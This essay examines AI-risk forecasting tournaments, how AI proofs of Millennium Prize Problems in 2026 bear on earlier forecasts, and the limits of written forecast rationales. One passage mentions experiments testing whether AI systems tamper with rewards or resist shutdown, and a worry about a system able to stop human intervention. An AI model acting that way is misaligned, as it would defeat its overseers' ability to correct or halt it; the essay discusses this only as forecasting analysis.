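Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If we treat each group's figures as one person's beliefs, the four results were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as likely on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters'. The results aren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the combined ratio is only between 2 and 4. If they were independent, we could multiply the four ratios to get about 65.

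Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

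Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but this still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Sceptics about AI can cite these results to support their expectation that the world will change slowly, but the support is weaker for AI itself, since anyone who assumed no change would have missed the IMO result.

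Forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions didn't tend to give either higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero for every risk it examined, none of them statistically significant. The two could still be related, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The score also combines questions about AI with questions about subjects such as hydrogen prices, so it could hide a relationship between accuracy on AI and views about AI risk. Four AI results are too few to test for that relationship with much confidence.

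### What LEAP's panel expected of AI in mathematics

LEAP is better for checking forecasters' reasons, because its panelists explained their forecasts and the relevant events followed within 15 months. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven open problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP asked panelists how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and a quarter said 50% or more.

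Forecasters with low estimates often cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years and argued that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs". Many thought that current language models couldn't provide these without a new architecture. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Forecasters with high estimates pointed to rapid progress on benchmarks and at the IMO. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for how fluids flow.

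The medians for 2027 and 2030 are close to what the base rate alone would give. If people solve one problem every 25 years on average, the chance of at least one solution within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). That is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. This suggests that the typical expert expected AI to make little difference before 2030, though the match may be a coincidence.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents took 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture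 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

### Whether the question has resolved

The mathematics is proved, but the forecasts may not resolve for years. Under the terms in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the question resolves "Yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people who found one testify to substantial help from AI. If AI only assisted, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

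Some forecasters took these terms to mean that the institute must be ready to award its prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), a solution must normally appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. A prize by the end of 2027 would therefore have required publication by the end of 2025, and a prize by the end of 2030 requires publication by the end of 2028.

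Neither proof can easily satisfy these rules. OpenAI said it doesn't intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The institute doesn't accept direct submissions anyway, but the two years won't begin unless OpenAI publishes in a suitable journal. The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers exceeded 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof.

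The institute responded on December 4 in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute regards the proof as historic but is withholding the money because mathematicians must also understand and broadly accept it. If FRI requires the institute to recognise a solution under its prize rules, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "No". But the question's terms mention only a report that somebody has found a solution, so FRI could reasonably decide that a statement from the institute is enough.

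The panel of five mathematicians could also face a difficult decision about Navier–Stokes. Both OpenAI and a rival team relied heavily on a strategy developed by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. After the announcement, Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice for the two of them to solve the problem themselves. If the panel thinks they would soon have solved it, it could decide that the solution did not depend on AI. The panel would need to convene only if someone classed the agents' work as assistance.

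Small differences in wording produce quite different forecasts. Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI working independently will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. A simpler Metaculus question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, stood at 38% in November 2025.

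### Which reasons held up

The low forecasters were right about the prize rules and mostly wrong about AI.

| Reason | Cited for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The prize rules impose a two-year wait | Lower forecasts | Held |
| One solution in 25 years indicates the future rate | Lower forecasts | Failed |
| Current AI can't do creative mathematics at this level | Lower forecasts | Failed |
| A solution needs a deep conceptual breakthrough | Lower forecasts | Unclear |
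| Progress on benchmarks will carry over to these problems | Higher forecasts | Held |
| DeepMind is close to solving one of the problems (reportedly Navier–Stokes) | Higher forecasts | OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes first |
| AI can help by exploring such problems numerically | Higher forecasts | Apparently not how AI solved Navier–Stokes |

Mathematicians had solved only one problem in 25 years, but forecasters who relied on this base rate were wrong to assume it would stay the same. At that rate, the chance of two solutions between the survey and November 20, 2026 was roughly one in 900. These forecasters also needed a reason to think that AI wouldn't change the rate, and they usually argued that current AI couldn't do this kind of work. One expert wrote that it "does not seem to be able to do this sort of creative mathematical work".

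The claim about conceptual breakthroughs is harder to assess. Most researchers on Navier–Stokes had been using computer simulations to look for a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that don't need a computer. He and Córdoba combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, but the force acting on their fluid wasn't smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. The AI systems found a way to make it smooth. So the problem may well have needed a breakthrough, but people had already made it. Forecasters who expected AI to help through numerical exploration were right that Navier–Stokes was a promising target, but seem to have been wrong about the method.

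Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on related equations, alleged that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the result, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Whoever deserves the credit, the result still counts against the claim that AI couldn't do such work, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were using AI too.

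For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody can currently follow the whole proof, so it is difficult to judge whether that suggestion counts as a conceptual breakthrough. Someone could defend the original claim by saying that the proof contains no new concept, only an enormous amount of work. But the claim would then be compatible with AI solving the problem, so it would no longer be a reason for a low forecast.

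Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP white paper, explained how these reasons affected his forecast in an interview published by the Forecasting Research Institute as *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast was low because of the two-year wait. His 2030 forecast was about twice the panel's median, mainly because he took Hassabis' statement seriously. He also thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI progress than overestimating it.

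Suppose another forecaster also gave 2% for 2027, but because AI could never do such mathematics. If the question resolves "No", both will have a Brier score of 0.0004, better than the 0.01 for the median expert's 10%. Only Mayland's reason would have been right, so he would be the better source of advice about AI in 2030. If FRI accepts a statement from the institute as enough, both will score 0.96, even though Mayland's only mistake would have been about how FRI applies its own terms. Part of the support for his 40% for 2030 was also weak, because Hassabis was nearly right about the date but OpenAI got there first.

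### XPT arguments that events have tested

The same check works for some of the arguments in the XPT's team rationales.

| XPT argument | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI research is a dead end for AGI (team 337) | AI has solved two Millennium Prize Problems | Weakened |
| Progress shows no clear sign of slowing (339) | The benchmark results and both proofs | Held so far |
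| Costs will soon exceed what companies can afford (341) | Rapid progress continued after 2024 | Wrong about the date |
| People will hand over responsibility for convenience (339) | Driverless taxis, and proofs that nobody fully understands | Partly supported |
| AI won't get control of anything dangerous enough (344) | Little public evidence about nuclear weapons | Mostly untested |
| Killing all but 5,000 people is too difficult (339) | None | Untested |
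| AI would have no reason to hunt down remote tribes (343) | None | Untested |

The claims about the limits of deep learning have held up worst. In 2022, team 343 was impressed that GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic. Four years later, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Team 337's claim was about AGI, however, and could still be true if mathematics is unusually easy for AI because a computer can check the answers. In 2025, one LEAP panelist predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics and code but would still struggle with informal reasoning about the open world. Anyone still arguing that current methods are a dead end would need to specify which abilities outside mathematics those methods will never produce.

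The evidence on sudden emergence is suggestive but limited. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described Claude's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which led to progress on a related problem. The proof followed about three months later. An ability can therefore appear quickly enough to surprise people who rely on tests from a few months earlier. But Alpöge was guiding the successful search, so the change wasn't due to the model alone, and one proof doesn't show that AI will suddenly surpass people at everything.

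On control, people have clearly let AI act without close supervision where it is useful. By April 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid taxi rides a week in the United States in cars that need no human intervention within their service areas. OpenAI's 10,000 agents exchanged almost 5 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, far more than any person could have read in that time. These cases support team 339's prediction that people would hand over responsibility for the sake of efficiency. They are much weaker evidence against team 344, which was discussing nuclear weapons, because a government can keep computers away from missiles even if its cities allow driverless taxis.

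No event since 2022 tests whether an AI could find and kill people in the Sahara or on remote islands. The arguments about incentives are nearly as hard to test. Experiments can show whether today's systems tamper with their rewards or resist being switched off. But the AI expert on team 341 worried about a system powerful enough to stop people from intervening, and a weaker system might behave differently because it has no chance of stopping them.

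### What this means for the forecasts to 2100

Events so far are much stronger evidence about when advanced AI might arrive than about whether it would kill everyone. Based on FRI's survey after the tournament, if both groups became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 and changed nothing else, the superforecasters' forecast of extinction by 2100 would rise to about 1% and the experts' to about 6%, which would still leave a sixfold gap.

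The superforecasters' underestimation of AI progress is also some reason to trust them less about the dangers of AI. The sceptics' argument that disasters on this scale are very rare has the same form as the argument that mathematicians solve one Millennium problem every 25 years, which failed because AI changed the rate. But researchers were deliberately trying to build the ability that changed the rate in mathematics, and they could check the results by computer. Unlike an AI working on a mathematical problem, an AI that tried to kill everyone would face opposition from people and governments. Skill at forecasting benchmark scores gives an expert no obvious advantage in judging whether it would succeed.

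Sceptics are also at a disadvantage for now because their claims can be refuted sooner. A single success refutes the claim that AI can't do something, but the claim that AI will do it by 2040 can't be refuted until then. A tally made in 2026 will therefore contain more refuted sceptics than refuted enthusiasts, even if both groups were equally unreliable.

More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favor the experts' view of timing by a factor of nine, whereas if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' view by a factor of only about 1.09.

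## What a written reason cannot show

Later events can show whether a reason was true, but not how the forecaster got from that reason to 0.38% instead of 3%. Forecasters seldom write that step down, and they may not know it themselves. Readers can't easily reconstruct it from a list of arguments, because the same list usually fits several very different probabilities.

### How much each argument counts

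Nadia and Leo list the same three arguments about extinction from AI: progress is fast, nobody yet knows how to align advanced systems, and some people live where an AI would struggle to reach them. Both would have put the probability of extinction at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, before considering any of these. They differ only in their likelihood ratios, the numbers by which they multiply their odds for each argument.

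| Argument | Nadia | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | 3 | 1.5 |
| Nobody knows how to align advanced AI | 4 | 2 |
| Some people live out of reach | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All three multiplied | 6 | 0.6 |
| Final forecast | 5.7% | 0.6% |

Nadia and Leo's forecasts end up almost tenfold apart, though the two never differ by more than a factor of 2.5 on any one argument. With eight arguments, a difference of a third on each would produce a gap that large. They could go through the list, agree that every item is true and relevant, and find no single item that explains the gap. Something like this may have happened in FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration, where the two groups gave similar lists of the best arguments on each side but finished with forecasts of 0.12% and 20%.

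The wording of the XPT rationales gives only a rough idea of how much weight forecasters put on each consideration. According to the extracts in Hadshar's write-up, some members of team 341 thought the logistics made killing nearly everyone "a very low probability event". The team used the same phrase about killing a tenth of humanity, yet the superforecasters' medians for the two outcomes differ more than fivefold. Team 342 argued that forecasters should "put less weight" on people who expect AGI soon, but the extract gives no figure.

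A list also leaves out how the arguments fit together. A forecaster might have two independent reasons to expect humanity to survive, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance of extinction is 1% if either reason is enough on its own, but 19% if survival depends on both. The forecaster could write the same two sentences in either case. Koçak and colleagues had their models record this structure for podcast guests. Yann LeCun gave three separate arguments that the risks are manageable, whereas Roman Yampolskiy relied on a single argument whose premises jointly support its conclusion. The XPT extracts rarely make the structure that clear.

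Researchers might be able to estimate the weights without asking forecasters for them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses studies in which stockbrokers assessed many stocks and clinical psychologists diagnosed many patients. Researchers used regression to estimate how much each indicator had affected the judgments, then compared the results with the weights people said they had used. The discrepancies were serious, although almost all the studies found some correspondence. A tournament could do the same by giving each forecaster thirty short scenarios that vary the pace of AI progress, the state of alignment research and the number of people in remote places. Leo's answers would show how he responds to changes in a scenario, which is probably related to, but not the same as, how he reached his real forecast.

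### Where the forecaster started

If Leo had agreed with all of Nadia's likelihood ratios but started from 0.1% instead of 1%, he would also have ended up at 0.6%. His list of arguments would be the same, but he and Nadia would instead need to discuss how common such disasters are in general, because they would agree about everything on the list.

XPT teams mentioned base rates more often than they stated them. Team 341 referred to "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate" for killing nearly everyone, but the extract doesn't give the rate. A reader might try to work it out from the sceptics' observation that no technology has ever killed a tenth of humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance that the next technology will do so at 1/(n + 2) after n technologies that haven't. That is about 1% for someone who counts 100 past technologies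 and about 0.1% for someone who counts 1,000. Two sceptics could therefore make this same observation but start from probabilities that differ tenfold, because they disagree about what counts as a technology.

Sometimes the forecaster has no prior to report. A person who has read about AI for ten years may never have had a forecast that the arguments hadn't influenced. If Leo's prior of 0.1% already reflects the thought that hardly anything could reach everyone, he counts remote survivors twice when he halves his odds because of them. His forecast should be about 1.2% rather than 0.6%.

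### What forecasters know but leave out

The guests Koçak and colleagues studied left 32.3% of their causal premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. These gaps matter because causal premises were the most common root of the disagreements about extinction. In conversation, people can often supply a missing premise if someone asks, but this is harder when they can't put what they know into words.

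The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to explain how. An experienced forecaster may have a similar feel for how governments respond to threats. One reader of Hadshar's write-up argued that extinction from AI would require humanity to lose some kind of struggle, so estimating its probability is partly a geopolitical forecast, and superforecasters know more about geopolitics than AI experts do. If so, the 0.38% estimate could rest partly on a sense of how conflicts go that no team wrote down.

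The worried forecasters may also rely on tacit judgement. The participant who forecast 22% during the tournament later said their forecast was probably in the 30s, but that they hadn't built an actual model lately. The forecast had risen by roughly half, and the comment contains no argument that a researcher could code. The increase may have been a sensible response to the news or just a change of mood.

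People usually trust tacit knowledge because it has proved accurate. They accept a diagnosis that a doctor can't fully explain if the doctor has an excellent record. Forecasters have no such record on extinction, so readers can't tell trained intuition from prejudice.

Other evidence is missing because people aren't allowed to share it. FRI's funders were concerned about hazardous information, so the organisers left risks from engineered pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them in a survey afterwards. The superforecasters' medians were 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction by 2100. The teams never debated these questions, so there are no team rationales for these forecasts. Someone who works at an AI company could also have relevant information they can't share when answering the AI questions. They could at least write that they are relying on something they can't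 disclose, so that readers know the written arguments are incomplete.

### Borrowing someone else's model

A participant who commented on Hadshar's write-up recalled that some people had deferred to the literature or to group averages, and that others had imitated Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise model with their own numbers. The participant estimated from memory that about an eighth of the group had done this.

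A rationale of this kind looks like six separate pieces of reasoning, but its writer has borrowed the decision about which six questions to ask. The same participant suspected that this decision matters, because people find it hard to imagine every step of a long argument and drift towards 50% on each. The arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be:

| Answer to all six premises | Resulting forecast |
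|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 11.8% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. Ten people who feel that each premise is slightly more likely than not would therefore seem to confirm his result, even if none of them knows anything about AI. To get 0.38%, they would need to average about 40% on each premise.

A forecaster who thinks Carlsmith has found the right questions should use them, and the new numbers can still contain independent information. Good Judgment's superforecasters used the same premises and their medians multiplied to 0.2%, so the structure doesn't force anyone to 5%. But unless the writers name Carlsmith, a researcher who counts arguments may treat one model as several people's independent discovery. Copied wording would reveal some of this, but the researcher couldn't tell from the text if someone had deferred to a published estimate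 and then written new arguments for it.

### Whether people know what persuaded them

Forecasters leave things out of their rationales, and Nisbett and Wilson argue that people are also often wrong about why they made a judgement. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

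Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a judgement like theirs, rather than by observing their own thinking. Nisbett and a colleague tested this idea. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The women rated the applicant and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed what the effects would be.

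| Judgement about the applicant | Correlation between the women's reports and the actual effects |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 |

The outsiders did about as well as the women on every judgement, and scored 0.98 on the judgement of intelligence. So even the accurate reports didn't require insight into one's own mind. Anyone who knows what people usually take as signs of intelligence could have produced them. Nisbett and Wilson propose counting a report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

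FRI's adversarial collaboration came fairly close to this test. The two groups' lists of arguments were so similar that a reader couldn't tell from them who held a view and who was describing it. But the groups had spent eight weeks hearing each other's arguments, and FRI had asked for the best arguments rather than the ones that had persuaded people.

People seem to be especially bad at noticing the influence of a number they have just seen. In another study Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students estimated how people had behaved in three experiments, some of them after learning what one participant had done. Those given this example reported relying on it moderately, whether it had affected their estimates strongly or not at all. XPT rationales are therefore unlikely to show whether the list of earlier estimates influenced anyone.

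These findings may not apply directly to forecasters. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Other psychologists reanalysed the job applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the women did have some access to their own reasoning. People choosing between identical stockings also have no real reason to report, while a forecaster who spends weeks on a question has probably considered some arguments consciously. Stockbrokers and clinicians had some idea of how much weight they gave each factor, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to formal training in how to weigh them. Many superforecasters have also learned rules, such as starting from a base rate. That could make their reports more accurate, or lead them to describe the rule when they did something else.

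### Reports made during the task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. They argue that people can reliably report what they are attending to while they work on a task. If a researcher later asks why they did something, and the answer depends on information they never attended to, they have to infer it. On this view, the shoppers never attended to position, so they made up a sensible answer.

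Ericsson and Simon also treat specific reports as better evidence than general ones. Someone who merely agrees that they broke a problem into smaller goals might say so without remembering anything. If they immediately name the goals, and these fit other evidence about how they solved the problem, their answer is much harder to explain unless they remember the steps. The geopolitical tournaments partly support this distinction, since the comparison classes forecasters wrote down predicted accuracy better than the boxes they ticked.

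*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) tested the point about timing. People who spoke while making a decision produced more material, and gave more insight into the steps involved, than people who reported afterwards. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats the dispute between the two pairs of psychologists as typical of polarised positions on introspection. The two pairs largely agree about forecasting, though, since both would distrust an answer to "Why did you say 0.4%?" written a week later.

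In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) contrast thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thinking. A forecasting rationale is an explanation. They were responding to the education researcher Peter Smagorinsky, who held that thinking "reaches a new level of articulation" when people put it into speech. If he is right, writing a rationale can change a forecast as well as explain it. If a forecaster drafts the arguments before settling on a number, the rationale may have caused the forecast, but someone with the same knowledge who wrote nothing might have given a different number.

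Thinking aloud also gives an incomplete record of a forecaster's reasoning. Ericsson and Simon note that people stop being aware of the intermediate steps in tasks they have repeated often. A superforecaster may therefore have little to report about their most practised steps. A long-range forecast can also take weeks, and important thoughts may occur when nobody is recording.

### Writing for teammates

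The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge other people's arguments. On their theory, people are naturally one-sided when they produce reasons and more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. The XPT's prizes for useful explanations added a financial reason to choose arguments that readers would like.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, a passage in the XPT is better evidence of what the writer expected teammates to accept than of what produced the forecast. Writers would tend to leave out arguments that take ten pages to explain and choose points that anyone can grasp quickly, such as the number of people in the Sahara. That might partly explain why so many team rationales mention survivors in remote places, although the extinction threshold explains it at least as well.

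Mercier and Sperber's theory allows that the arguments can be sincere, since the point that persuades a writer's teammates is often the one that persuaded the writer. The theory also predicts that groups will reason well when their members test each other's arguments, yet the XPT's forecasts converged little. Mercier and Sperber could answer that many participants hardly argued with the other side.

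FRI has the data to partly test whether a written reason produced a forecast, because participants gave reasons both before and after they joined a team. Suppose someone working alone writes about their doubts over AI timelines, then adds a paragraph about remote survivors after joining a team, but never changes their forecast. The new paragraph probably didn't produce the forecast. It could still have kept the forecast from rising, so the evidence would only be suggestive.

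### Silent forecasters and lost minority views

When most of a team stays out of the discussion, as reportedly happened in one XPT group, the written rationale may reflect the views of different people than the median forecast does. In a team of 20, for example, the seven who write might forecast around 2% and the other 13 around 0.2%. The team's median would be close to 0.2%, but most of its arguments would come from people who thought the risk was ten times higher.

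Summaries can also leave out views that don't fit the drafter's categories. Team 337 described its debate as one between "optimists" and "pessimists", and reported that the pessimists "did not seem to think that regulation was possible". The words "did not seem" suggest that the drafter was inferring other people's opinions. A member who expected advanced AI soon and thought alignment would be hard, but trusted people to contain the damage, would fit neither camp. The median answers of Good Judgment's superforecasters add up to roughly that view, so it isn't unusual.

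The loss is smaller if researchers only want to know which arguments exist. People who write nothing often have nothing to add, and when several teams work separately, an argument that one drafter leaves out may appear in another team's summary. The loss is more serious for researchers who want to know how common a view was or which views the same person held, because they need the individual comments and a record of who wrote none.

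### The requirement of total evidence

Even a sincere and careful writer can't show on paper that a probability is the right one for them to hold. A person may know that 90% of the flights from a city leave on time, and also that the pilots went on strike this morning. The inference from the first fact to a 90% chance of leaving on time is sound, but the person shouldn't believe its conclusion. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the principle that a probability should rest on everything its holder knows the requirement of total evidence.

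A rationale includes only some of what its writer knows. Readers can check whether the stated reasons support the forecast, but not whether an unstated fact would change it. If the writer adds "I have considered everything relevant", readers can't check that either. The XPT's five million words have the same limitation, because no participant could have listed everything they knew about technology, governments and people.

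How much readers should learn from a set of reasons also depends on how the writer selected them, and different selection methods could produce identical text. Suppose ten independent considerations each have a 60% chance of pointing towards safety if the risk is low and a 40% chance if it is high. If a writer picks three at random and all three point towards safety, the likelihood ratio in favour of low risk is (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4. If the writer looks through all ten and reports three that point towards safety, readers learn only that at least three did. The chance of that is 98.8% if the risk is low and 83.3% if it is high, so the ratio is only about 1.2.

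Readers can sometimes show that a forecast didn't rest on everything relevant. If they know an important fact that the rationale doesn't mention, they can ask the forecaster about it and see whether the forecast changes. They could, for instance, raise team 338's oxygen example with someone who gives 0.4% because an AI would have to hunt people down. A change would show that the original forecast had left out something relevant, while no change would rule out only that one omission.

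### Partial remedies

Organisers could narrow most of these gaps by asking for more than a paragraph of text.

| Remedy | Gap it narrows | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| State a starting probability | Unstated priors | Whether the forecaster had one before the organisers asked |
| Give a likelihood ratio for each argument | Unstated weights | Tacit evidence, and overlap between arguments |
| Forecast under stated conditions | The weight of particular assumptions | The reasons for each conditional forecast |
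| Record reasons before discussion | Persuasion, conformity and lost minority views | Priors, weights and the influence of earlier reading |
| Say what would change the forecast | Which reasons the number depends on | Whether the forecaster would really change it |

The first two remedies work best together, because researchers can then check whether a forecast matches the reasons given for it. If Leo reports a starting point of 1% and ratios of 1.5, 2 and 0.2, his forecast should be 0.6%. If he forecasts 5% instead, his odds are about 8.7 times higher than his stated reasons imply. Either he has made a mistake or he is relying on something he hasn't written down, and the size of the gap gives an idea of how much it matters. The organisers should collect the ratios before he settles on a forecast, since he could otherwise choose them to fit. They should also ask him to take the earlier arguments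 into account when he gives each ratio, because arguments can overlap. The first two do, for example, since fast progress leaves less time to work on alignment.

Forecasters need less self-knowledge to make conditional forecasts than to explain their reasons. FRI's questions about extinction if AGI arrives by 2070 showed that little of the disagreement came from AGI timelines, which the lists of arguments hadn't made clear. But if a superforecaster answers 1% to such a question, that number also needs explaining.

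Recording forecasters' reasons before discussion is the easiest way to reduce the effects of an audience, and the XPT's first stage did this. The method would work better if forecasters kept brief notes as they worked instead of writing an explanation at the end. A small group could also think aloud while answering the extinction question, and researchers could compare what they said with what they later wrote.

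Asking forecasters what would change their forecast can reveal stated reasons that don't affect it. If Leo would stay at 0.6% even after learning that an AI could easily reach the Sahara, remote survivors can't be as important to him as his rationale suggests. His answer is still a prediction about himself, though, and participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration sometimes made very different predictions after thinking for an hour than after thinking for ten minutes.

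Any remedy that asks for extra numbers carries the risk that Nisbett and Wilson identified, because people usually answer questions about their own thinking whether or not they know the answer. Organisers could test for this by asking some forecasters again a month later, without showing them their earlier answers. If Leo's stated prior has moved from 1% to 0.1% while his forecast and list of arguments have stayed the same, he probably made up at least one of those priors to fill in the form.
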